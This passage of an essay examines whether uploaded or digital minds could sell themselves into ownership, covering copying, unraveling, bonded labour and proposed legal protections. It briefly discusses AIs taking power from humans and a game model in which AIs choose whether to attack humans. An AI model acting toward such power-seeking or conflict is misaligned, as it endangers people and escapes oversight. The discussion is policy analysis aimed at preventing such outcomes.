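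If the host had archived the first Greta, someone could wake her and ask whether she accepts the whole series of edits. Her refusal would be strong evidence that the host had bypassed her judgement. It shouldn't settle the question, though, because many people are content at fifty with things that would have horrified them at twenty. The last Greta has to live with the result, so if she enjoys proofreading, nobody should force her to stop or reverse the edits against her will.

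But she can go on proofreading without the contract. The contract matters only if she later wants to leave, and she agreed to be held in that situation only after the host's edits had made her almost indifferent to it. A judge could therefore let her keep the job and refuse to enforce the clause against quitting. If the edits work as the host expects, it will lose very little by this. If she does ask to leave and the host makes an eleventh edit to change her mind, it will be treating her as the hotel company treated Dov.

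## Would competition spread such contracts?

Greta's host had to make ten edits to her before she would sell her right to quit for $1,000. In a competitive market, a host might instead find the few emulations who already accept such terms and copy them. This selection by copying changes who is in the workforce. What existing workers agree to can also change, through a separate process called unraveling. Some people give up a protection to gain an advantage, keeping it starts to look suspicious, and then others give it up too.

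### Copying the people who agree

Suppose one of 1,000 emulations is willing to sell herself, and hosts copy only her. After ten doublings there are 1,024 of her and still 999 other people, so she makes up just over half of the population. After twenty doublings she makes up 99.9 per cent, so nearly everyone will sign even though nobody has changed their mind about self-sale.

Hosts would probably copy some of the others too, but this would only slow the process. If the willing line doubles in each round of copying and every other line grows by 50%, the willing line still reaches about half of the population after 24 rounds.

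Hanson described this kind of selection in Extropy in 1994. Human values evolve slowly, because generations are long and children pick up many of their values outside the family. An upload's copy starts with the same values as the original, and the population can grow as fast as factories can build hardware. As copying pushed wages down, selection would favour capable people who will work for little and still find life worth living. Before long, most uploads would share the values of "the few initial uploads with the most extreme values". Investors could speed this up by lending to people with extreme and pliable values, who would be the most likely to repay. Someone might also try to change uploads' values with drugs or torture, restoring the same saved state after each failure. Hanson doesn't recommend this, and he suspects people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

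But accepting low wages is different from accepting an owner. A monk may live on very little and still insist on being free to leave the monastery. Hanson also thinks evolution would eventually favour the families who earned the best long-term return on new copies and skills, and families who copied themselves too eagerly would lose out. A free family can spend its profits on more copies of itself, while an owned family grows only if its owner wants more of it. There are billions of chickens, for example, because farmers want eggs. People who sell themselves would therefore take over only if buyers preferred them to free workers.

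Bostrom and Shulman warn of an exploited underclass of compliant copies if the market rewards compliance. They also warn that if nobody regulates this kind of evolution, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run will override the values of existing governments and voters. In the example above, if every copy had a vote, the willing line could repeal a ban on self-sale after ten doublings.

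### When keeping a right looks suspicious

In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the legal scholar Scott Peppet describes how people lose a protection by unraveling. People with clean medical records or impressive credit scores want to reveal them to get better treatment. Anyone who stays silent then looks as if they have "something to hide", in the words of a review in Jotwell. People with slightly worse records now do better by revealing theirs too, and the same then applies to people with even worse records. Peppet argues that disclosure starts as a free choice and becomes more coerced.

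The terms people ask for in a contract can also reveal information about them. Aghion and Hermalin (1990), in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency*, imagine an entrepreneur who knows her project will probably succeed and wants to convince an investor. She can offer to give up her house if the project fails, which would be a much riskier promise for someone with a bad project. She might prefer to keep her house safe and have the investor treat her as average, but if she doesn't make the offer, the investor will assume her project is bad. A law that protects debtors' homes can make both kinds of entrepreneur better off, because the one with the good project no longer has to risk her house and the one with the bad project now looks average. Their list of laws that protect debtors includes a ban on debt slavery.

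They apply the same reasoning to maternity leave. A woman who is unlikely to become pregnant might offer to give up leave for higher pay. Other women may then do the same to avoid revealing that they expect to have children, and too few workers end up with leave. The right to quit is similar, because the workers who value it most are often those most likely to use it.

Suppose that the expected cost to an employer of a worker quitting ranges from 0 for the most settled worker to 100 for the most restless, with equal numbers of workers at every level. Each worker knows her own figure, but employers don't. A worker who signs away the right to quit loses twice her figure, so someone with a figure of 10 loses 20. Employers compete for staff, so they pay people the full value of their work minus what they expect to lose when people quit.

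If the law bans waivers, employers can't tell workers apart, so they deduct the average of 50 from everyone's pay. If waivers are legal, a worker who signs avoids the deduction. At first, signing is worthwhile for anyone who would lose less than 50 by it, which means workers with figures below 25. Once they have signed, the remaining workers are more likely to quit on average, so employers increase the deduction and a few more workers sign.

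| Stage | Deduction for workers who keep the right to quit | Who prefers to sign |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | Figures below 25 |
| Second | 62.5 | Figures below 31.3 |
| Third | 65.6 | Figures below 32.8 |
| Final | 66.7 | Figures below 33.3 |

The process stops when the last worker to sign gives up exactly as much as she saves. If everyone with a figure below *t* signs, the others have an average figure of (*t* + 100)/2, so:

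2*t* = (*t* + 100)/2, which gives *t* = 33.3

The third of workers with the lowest figures sign. The other two thirds keep the right to quit but earn 16.7 less than they would under a ban. Workers with figures between 25 and 33.3 are also worse off than under a ban, even though they chose to sign. For example, someone with a figure of 30 gives up something worth 60 to avoid a deduction of 66.7, but under a ban the deduction would have been only 50. Three quarters of workers lose, and the most settled quarter gain. Employers gain nothing, because competition makes them pass on their savings in wages.

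These results depend on how much workers lose by signing.

| Worker's loss from signing, as a multiple of what the employer saves | Share who sign | Share worse off than under a ban | Average change per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | All | None | +25 |
| 1 | All | One half | 0 |
| 1.5 | One half | Two thirds | −6.3 |
| 2 | One third | Three quarters | −5.6 |
| 5 | One ninth | Nine tenths | −2.5 |

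If workers value the right to quit less than employers value its removal, everyone signs and a ban would do harm. If workers value it much more, few sign. Unraveling would therefore spread a mild restriction, such as a promise not to quit in the middle of a project, more easily than lifelong ownership. Ownership also exposes even the most settled workers to mistreatment, because the threat of leaving protects people who never carry it out. If losing this protection made every worker another 50 worse off, nobody in the original example would gain by signing. A series of mild restrictions could still add up to a severe one.

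Employers of emulations may not need waivers to find out who is likely to quit. They could run one copy of a worker for a year and see whether she left, or check how long her other copies stayed in similar jobs. Unraveling would then mainly affect people without a record, such as the newly uploaded.

Aghion and Hermalin also say that a ban can reduce efficiency when people differ so much that the good ones can stand out at no extra cost. In their model, a ban can't improve efficiency if the uninformed side, such as a single dominant employer, has all the bargaining power, because it would bear the cost of sorting workers itself. They add that workers may not need a law if they bargain together, since a union that wants one contract for all its members has no reason to let some of them signal that they are better than the rest. A large family of copies could bargain in the same way.

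Unraveling also happens less often than the theory might suggest. Cooper (2023), in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel?*, notes that firms readily advertise low prices but seem reluctant to reveal how they use customers' data. If silence always looked bad, the firms with the best practices would publish them and the others would have to follow. Cooper says the market may be failing, or customers may be getting what they want.

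### How other people's contracts can remove your options

Many American employers before the 1930s hired only workers who promised not to join a union. Congress outlawed these "yellow-dog" contracts in 1932. The economist Kaushik Basu wants a better justification for such bans than the usual ones. In *Global Labor Standards* (2005), he complains that people justify banning bonded labour with "hand-waving references" to third parties. He also rejects voiding a contract merely because one side is much more powerful, because rich people would then stop making contracts with poor people, who would find it harder to get loans.

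Basu (2007) proposes in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market* that a type of contract can harm people even when each individual contract harms nobody. One worker who gives up her right to join a union has no noticeable effect on anyone else. But if thousands do it, employers may offer much worse terms to those who refuse, and the people who care most about unions will suffer. On this view, the reason for a ban is to protect workers who don't want to sign, rather than to protect signers from their own choices.

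Basu argues that contracts that are each harmless could together do harm, just as grains of sugar that nobody can taste individually can together sweeten a cup of coffee. He imagines three workers who would each rather sign, and who don't notice when one of the others does. All three could still prefer a world in which nobody had signed to one in which everybody had. Each signature would then look like an improvement, but after the third, everyone would be worse off. Basu acknowledges that he has only shown this to be logically possible. A simpler explanation is that each contract does a tiny amount of harm, as in the example of the deductions, where one more signature among a million workers would barely affect anybody's pay.

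Genicot (2001), in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom*, describes how bondage can drive out bank loans. In her model, poor farm workers earn nothing in the lean season and need to borrow until the harvest. They own nothing a bank could seize, but banks lend to them anyway because a worker who doesn't repay will never get another bank loan. A landlord can offer to support workers all year in exchange for their labour at harvest time. Workers who default on a bank loan could then turn to the landlord, so losing access to bank loans is less of a threat and the banks stop lending. The workers would have preferred a loan, but they now choose bondage because it is better than no credit.

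The landlord's offer only has to be good enough to deter banks from lending. In Genicot's example, workers earn 2 at harvest time. With bank loans they could consume about 0.95 in each season, but the landlord gives them 0.88, about 7 per cent less. The model covers only consumption, not anything else the landlord might do to them.

A ban helps these workers if they are productive enough for banks to lend to them once bondage is illegal, but not if banks would still refuse them. Genicot's result also depends on whether the landlord can commit to treating defaulters fairly well. If workers expect him to take advantage of their desperation, they will be afraid to default and banks can keep lending. But a landlord who could afford to bribe borrowers to default might deter banks from lending without ever paying a bribe.

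A new copy that needs to borrow the price of its hardware is in a similar position. If it could escape the debt by giving itself to a host who promised to keep it running, ordinary lenders might refuse to lend to it. Legal slavery could therefore make debt less available, which is a problem for Hanson's argument that debt should be good enough for lenders. The problem would be smaller if lenders could claim the sale price or recover the debt from the new owner.

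Making it easier to leave can also hurt workers who have not yet been hired. In 2011 the United Arab Emirates allowed migrant workers to move to a new employer at the end of their contract without the old employer's written permission. According to a study described in *What happens when you release people from bonded labor in the Emirates?*, by Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, migrants already in the country earned more as a result. But the study also suggests that employers wanted fewer new migrants and paid them less. Similarly, a right to quit might help emulations already running but leave more stored minds switched off.

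### Would buyers want to own their workers?

Hanson argues in *The Future of Slavery* that most jobs in an emulation economy would be too complex for full control, because resentful workers do complex jobs badly. He thinks owning workers would gain employers little beyond what they could get from debts or ordinary jobs, though he expects monitoring workers and preventing escapes to become easier.

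He also points out that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and puts their share at about 10 per cent in the Roman Empire and the American South. That figure is far too low for the South, where the 1860 census counted about four million enslaved people in a population of roughly twelve million. So slavery can become very widespread when it suits the main industry.

A shortage of willing people wouldn't stop such contracts from spreading among emulations. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, copies of one productive slave could fill every job in which slavery was profitable. The number of slaves would therefore depend almost entirely on the number of such jobs.

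Bryan Caplan thinks "a large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves". He expects most people, and therefore most legal systems, not to regard ems as human. The people who made the first ems could choose to copy docile people. Caplan argues that, without moral or legal barriers, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that owners don't know what each worker is capable of. An owner could find out what an em is capable of by giving a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, and could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain if it did worse. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, and if they weren't, he would regard this arrangement as a great outcome.

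Caplan is right that cheap copying would give owners information that no plantation owner had. But an owner could also use copies to compare ways of managing people. The owner could threaten fifty copies of an engineer, give fifty others good pay and the right to quit, and see which group designed better bridges. If Hanson is right about complex jobs, the free engineers would do better, and a selfish owner would stop using threats. Testing would favour slavery mainly in jobs where fear works and the owner can easily measure the results.

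Caplan's prediction also doesn't depend on contracts. If the law treats ems as property, their owners have no reason to ask them to sign anything. Hanson expects the first ems to be successful people who volunteer for scanning in a world that forbids slavery. So the two economists disagree partly about how much legal protection ems would have at the start.

Hanson's point about resentment applies less to someone who sold herself gladly. But she might stay without being owned, so a buyer would gain little from being able to force her to stay. The right to copy her could be worth much more. A buyer might let a talented surgeon manage her own work and still insist on owning her, because he could then sell a million copies of her.

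The value of that right would depend on wages. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* explains the economist Evsey Domar's 1970 argument that slavery and serfdom are more likely when labour is scarce and wages would otherwise be high. Copying would make most kinds of labour abundant. One commenter on *The Future of Slavery* points out that if ems earned only 0.1 per cent more than they cost to run, an owner who spent 0.1 per cent on monitoring them would make no profit. Hanson makes a similar point in *Superintelligence 18*, calling it "fanciful" to imagine employers selecting people who would donate everything to them. People earning little more than subsistence have little to donate. Another commenter replied that people facing starvation would agree to extensive experiments on their minds in return for almost no guarantees.

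The argument from low wages is weaker for rare skills and for the early years of an emulation economy, before copying pushes wages down. Someone who bought the first emulated surgeon could make a fortune before other surgeons uploaded themselves.

### Which conditions decide the outcome?

| Condition | Self-sale is more likely to spread if | It is more likely to stay rare if |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | One person's signature covers all her copies | Each copy can refuse |
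| Type of work | Owners can easily measure it and fear improves it | It depends on judgement and goodwill |
| Wages | Workers earn much more than they cost to run | Workers earn barely enough to run |
| Information | Employers use waivers to judge who will stay | Employers can check the records of earlier copies |
| Credit | Ordinary lenders can't collect their debts | Ordinary lenders can collect |
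| Law | Hosts can hold people who want to leave | People who want to leave can do so |

The rule on whether a contract binds the signer's copies probably matters most. Unraveling can stop partway, as it did when a third of workers had signed, but selection can continue as long as hosts make even slightly more money from people who sell themselves. If each copy could refuse, buyers would get only one worker per signature and would have much less reason to seek out people who sign easily.

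The commenter who discussed monitoring costs also thinks a slight preference among customers or a minor legal obstacle could eliminate slavery, because free and owned labour would cost nearly the same. If a bridge designed by slaves costs $100 and one designed by free engineers costs $101, many people will pay the extra dollar. But if customers can't tell who did the work, or don't care, the price difference could put the free engineers out of business.

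### "A rival would do worse"

A host might regret these pressures but say that it can't resist them alone, because if it gave workers the right to quit, less scrupulous competitors would undercut it and the workers would end up with a worse owner. Bradley and Saad consider a version of this excuse from the makers of Emma, who say that treating her ethically would let a less ethical company capture the market first.

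Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning has a "perversely self-fulfilling character". If every company acts on it, they create the race they say they fear, when they would have much less to fear if they all ignored it and treated emulations well. They also think the leading company has a special duty not to contribute to such a race, and that people who want to harm some individuals for the sake of others should have to meet a very high standard of proof. They acknowledge that the self-fulfilment point may not settle the matter, because the ethics of technological races is difficult.

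The excuse is sometimes true. A small host that refused to buy people might go bankrupt without freeing anyone, and its rivals might buy the same people on harsher terms. But this would justify only the restrictions the host needed to survive. If it could stay in business by asking for two years of service, it couldn't use its rivals as an excuse for demanding a lifetime. A sincere host would support a law that bound its rivals as well. If it lobbied against such a law, competition would not be its only reason for wanting to own people.

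## What rules have been proposed?

A law that bound all competing hosts would have to list what nobody may buy. The list could contain only permanent ownership, or it could also include most copying, editing and deletion. A longer list would prevent more abuse, but it would also leave fewer choices to an emulation who understands the terms and wants to sign.

### Waivable and compulsory rights

Suppose the law gave every emulation a right to a virtual body and to run at human speed. Hanson objects that somebody has to pay for such rights, just as a restaurant has to pay for drinks it must give away. Under the costs and returns assumed earlier for retired copies, $10 of savings would keep an emulation running forever at the slower speed, but she would need $10,000 to run forever at human speed. If she had only $10 and couldn't waive the right, her host might have to switch her off.

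One reply is to let emulations waive these rights. A host could then not run a mind in bad conditions without first getting its consent, and an emulation who liked a slow life could agree. But hosts could copy whoever waived most readily, and unraveling could push others into waiving too.

Another reply is that many rights, such as the right to own property, only require others to leave the emulation alone, so nobody has to buy hardware to respect them. This is true, but a ban on binding contracts can also make a mind too expensive to run. Suppose an emulation costs her host 100 a year to run, and her freedom to quit makes her work worth 20 less to the host. If her work would be worth 150 under a binding contract, it is worth 130 without one, and the host will still run her, though it may cut her pay by up to 20. If it would be worth 110 with the contract, it is worth 90 without one, and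 no host will run her. A compulsory right to quit would therefore lower most emulations' pay and leave a few of them switched off.

The law could avoid some of this cost by making only the right to withdraw a waiver compulsory. An emulation could then agree to run slowly or do without a body, and change her mind later. If her host couldn't afford what she now wanted, it would have to let her move elsewhere. She would lose only the extra money a buyer would have paid for a waiver she couldn't withdraw.

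### Limits on length and scope

An emulation could still sell her work under a rule that set a maximum term. Suppose her work brings the buyer the same profit every year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. A buyer who would pay $1,000,000 for her work for ever would pay about $379,000 for five years of it and $851,000 for twenty. Someone who needed money for a child's operation could therefore raise most of it without signing for life.

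A fast emulation would lose much more money under the limit. At a thousand times human speed, five years of her experience last less than two days, and the same buyer would pay only about $500 for them. But a limit in calendar years would let a host keep her working for thousands of years of her own time. If the limit counted only her own time, the host could pause her between jobs and spread five years of work over a century. The contract should probably have both limits and end when it reaches either one.

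A short contract can also have permanent effects. If it allowed unlimited editing, the host could spend the first month making the uploaded person want to renew. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making too many permanent choices early on, especially changes that could remove the will to reverse them. A contract should therefore specify the work, and the host should have to ask permission separately before it edits, copies or deletes anyone.

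### Leaving for good

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think there is a case for giving digital people rights to own property, make contracts and sue. They also consider a right to wages, protection against torture and the option to be turned off. They don't favor granting as many rights as possible, because some could make it easier for AIs to take power from humans.

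Since a host can restart a digital person from a saved file, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently. Hosts would not be allowed to reload copies that had objected to being reloaded. This would prevent a host from undoing a worker's suicide by starting her latest saved file. But the host could still load a state saved an hour before she objected, so the ban would have to cover every state saved since she became a separate copy. The host could still make a new copy from the original's file, with permission, but it should have to tell the new copy that the last one asked to leave.

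This right would be little disadvantage to a contented worker, since she need not use it, but it would be a greater one to a copy who wanted to borrow money to buy her hardware, because a lender would worry that she might end her life before repaying.

A right to pause oneself would be a less drastic way out for someone who hates her job but wants to live. It would work only if somebody other than the host kept the file and had the money to wake her.

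Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, think the state could switch off a dangerous AI even if the AI had a right to continued existence, as long as the state followed due process and saved everything needed to restart it. They compare this to quarantine or detention before trial, and think permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. Their argument does not cover a host who pauses an uploaded worker until she agrees to stay, because the worker gets no hearing and threatens nobody.

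Alexander and Simon propose a "non-derogable" right, which in human rights law means one that a government may not suspend even in an emergency. The term does not establish whether the person who has the right can give it up.

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes stricter rules that would make it a crime to delete a digital agent. Each agent would own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it thinks. Nobody could overwrite an agent without its consent. An emulation's equivalent of weights would be the file that holds her mind. If the law enforced her ownership of that file, a host could not keep her by refusing to release it.

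Sekatskaya says these property rights should be inalienable, like the right to bodily integrity. People can consent to surgery but can't sell a surgeon permanent control of their bodies. By the same reasoning, an emulation could allow an edit to her file but never sell it.

These rules could leave some willing signers worse off. If consent were no defence to deletion, the copy of Omar who audited accounts could not choose to be deleted at five o'clock, even if he still wanted to be. Storing him might not cost much, though. Bostrom and Shulman think that, for today's most advanced AIs, it may be reasonable to spend about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on saving their final states. A bigger problem is that a new copy who could never give up her computer couldn't offer it as security for a loan, so lenders might not fund its purchase. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count agents that can copy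 themselves, and therefore whether a thousand copies of one person would own a thousand files or share one.

### Checks on the mind and its consent

Lawmakers could also restrict which minds hosts may create. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring that sentient digital minds be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave. This would rule out a worker whose host had edited her so that she couldn't complain, but not Pim, the designed hotel manager, who never wants to refuse even though he may be able to.

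Another proposed rule would ban simulating living people without their consent. Because uploading may destroy the brain, the law might regard many uploaded people as dead, so the ban would need to cover them too.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that, to protect people from harmful edits, an earlier saved state could observe the effects of a change and approve or veto it. For example, a copy of the proofreader Greta from before her ten edits could veto them. The host shouldn't choose which copy to wake, because it could pick the one from after the ninth edit, which would probably approve. An independent archive could keep a copy from before the first edit, but it would need good security, since a thief could run a stolen copy.

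The earlier Greta would also need somewhere to live after giving her opinion. The review would delay a worker who really wanted the edit, but a one-day review for a year-long edit would add only about 0.3 per cent to the cost of running her.

The check on consent should begin before anyone edits the emulation. An official could question the emulation without the buyer present, as in Virginia's courts. But a host can practise the offer on copies first. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses that someone could then exploit in every other copy. The official should therefore ask for records of every copy who heard the offer, including those who refused.

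### Limits on copying

Bostrom and Shulman want to regulate how digital minds reproduce. Companies and states may not care about the minds they create as parents care about children, so the rules should prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough. Unlimited copying could also bankrupt a basic income scheme and let someone mass-produce voters. They suggest that illegally mass-produced copies might have less political power than similar minds, to discourage people from making them. This would punish the copies for how somebody else created them, although they would still be free to work and make contracts.

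A limit on copies per person would prevent copies of one unusually compliant worker from filling a whole industry. It would also prevent a talented surgeon from exceeding the limit, even if she and her copies wanted more. Letting each new copy refuse the original's contract would interfere less with people who are happy to be copied. But a host could still make a million copies of someone who always agrees, so a limit might be useful as well.

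Some restrictions would protect investors instead of workers. Bostrom and Shulman think AIs might need limits on selling the valuable intellectual property they embody, because otherwise nobody would pay to train them. If a hospital had paid to train an emulated surgeon, such a rule might stop her from selling a copy of herself to a rival. It should still let her work for the rival, because otherwise the hospital would have a way to keep her from leaving.

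### Does a right to make contracts include selling oneself?

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, which corporations already have. Their main aim is to protect humans. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. If only one side attacks, it gets a payoff of 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Whatever one side does, the other does better by attacking, so both attack. They could promise each other peace, but nobody could enforce the promise, because the loser would have no court to sue in after the war.

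Courts can enforce small contracts, though. If both sides gain 3 from each trade, after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a surprise attack. An AI also needs property rights, or someone could confiscate what it earned. It needs the right to sue for injuries, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their price.

Corporations are a worrying model for preventing self-sale, since people buy and sell them. But allowing AIs to sell themselves would undermine the reason for giving them these rights. Humans and AIs keep the peace because they expect to go on trading, and a buyer who owns an AI no longer has to trade with it. If the AI regretted the sale, it might again do better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein also rely on ordinary courts. If an emulation sold herself and then left, these courts might make her pay damages but wouldn't send her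 back. A right to make contracts therefore doesn't have to include a right to sell oneself, though a statute should explicitly exclude it.

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish between corporations, which the law creates as legal persons, and human beings, whom it recognises as persons because of facts about them. The second kind of personhood brings freedom from slavery. Alexander and Simon quote Schwitzgebel's remark that corporate personhood "barely touches the problem of slavery and murder". An emulation with only a corporation's rights might be able to own a house but still be someone else's property.

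In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as something societies confer to solve practical problems, and they would let societies grant its rights and duties separately. An AI could, for example, make contracts and pay fines without having a vote. They compare this to property, where someone may have a right to use land but not to sell it. Lawmakers could likewise let an emulation rent out her labour without letting her sell herself.

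Letting lawmakers choose which rights and duties to bundle together could also let them bring back slavery. Roman owners could give a slave a fund, called a *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability was limited to that fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest something similar for AI agents, which might need capital or insurance to cover the harm they cause. A law could hold an emulation responsible for damage and give the rest of her earnings to her host, much as the Alabama court treated slaves as persons only when they committed crimes. Leibo and colleagues warn that it becomes horribly easy to justify suffering once people describe a group as mere means. Lawmakers should therefore include the right to leave in every bundle for emulations.

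### Who would look inside the computer?

All these rules are difficult to enforce when the host owns the computer and can control what leaves it.

| Proposal | Who might notice a breach | How a host could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Shulman's rules on consent and copying | Inspectors with access to private computers | Encrypt the emulation |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse's rights and design standards | The emulation, or someone who tests minds before use | Cut her off from the network |
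| Alexander and Simon's hearings before suspension | The court that holds the hearing | Pause her without telling the court |
| Sekatskaya's ownership of one's own weights | Other AIs and humans, who would police each other | Keep a secret second file |
| Salib and Goldstein's contract and property rights | The emulation or a trading partner, by suing | Stop her from contacting anyone |
| Leibo and colleagues' separate bundles | Registrars and the companies that supply AI models | Run her without registering her |

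Under the proposals that depend on lawsuits or complaints, the people who most need help are the least likely to get it. Registration could help if businesses refused to buy work from anyone without a certificate, but a host could sell a captive's work under a registered worker's name. Leibo and colleagues also want the few companies that train large AI models to check an agent's registration before serving it. This wouldn't catch hidden emulations, because an emulation doesn't need anyone else's model and can run on any computer that is powerful enough.

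Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society must be able to monitor any hardware that could hold a digital mind, including private computers. They suggest a service like the ones that protect children from abuse. To protect the owner's privacy, a digital inspector could have full access to a machine, report whether a crime was happening, and then discard its memories of the visit. If its code were public, anyone could check how it worked. This inspector would have much the same job as the citizen's copy in Hanson's sealed safe, so if it were a person, it too would need to consent to losing its memories. It could also miss an emulation that the host had hidden with good enough cryptography.

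A host could also send the file to a country without inspectors. Bostrom and Shulman prefer rules that several countries adopt together, partly because a country that imposed heavy burdens alone might fall behind.

Rules that raise wages would make hidden slavery more tempting. In Hanson's blog post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, an emulation costs $10 a year to run, but the market wage is $100. Many people would then want to copy emulations illegally, run them on secret computers, and torture them into working. Hanson thinks it might be very hard to detect this without continually inspecting everything that could contain a computer. He considers it much safer to let wages fall close to running costs than to impose a minimum wage or limit copying.

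In Hanson's example, a hidden slave saves the owner $90 a year. If inspectors found one in a hundred such slaves each year, the fine would have to exceed $9,000 per slave to make the crime unprofitable. If the market wage were $11, a fine of just over $100 would be enough. Low wages would therefore make the law much easier to enforce, but they would also make it nearly impossible for indebted copies to repay what they owed. Unless those copies could quit while still in debt, his solution would replace hidden slavery with legal debt bondage.
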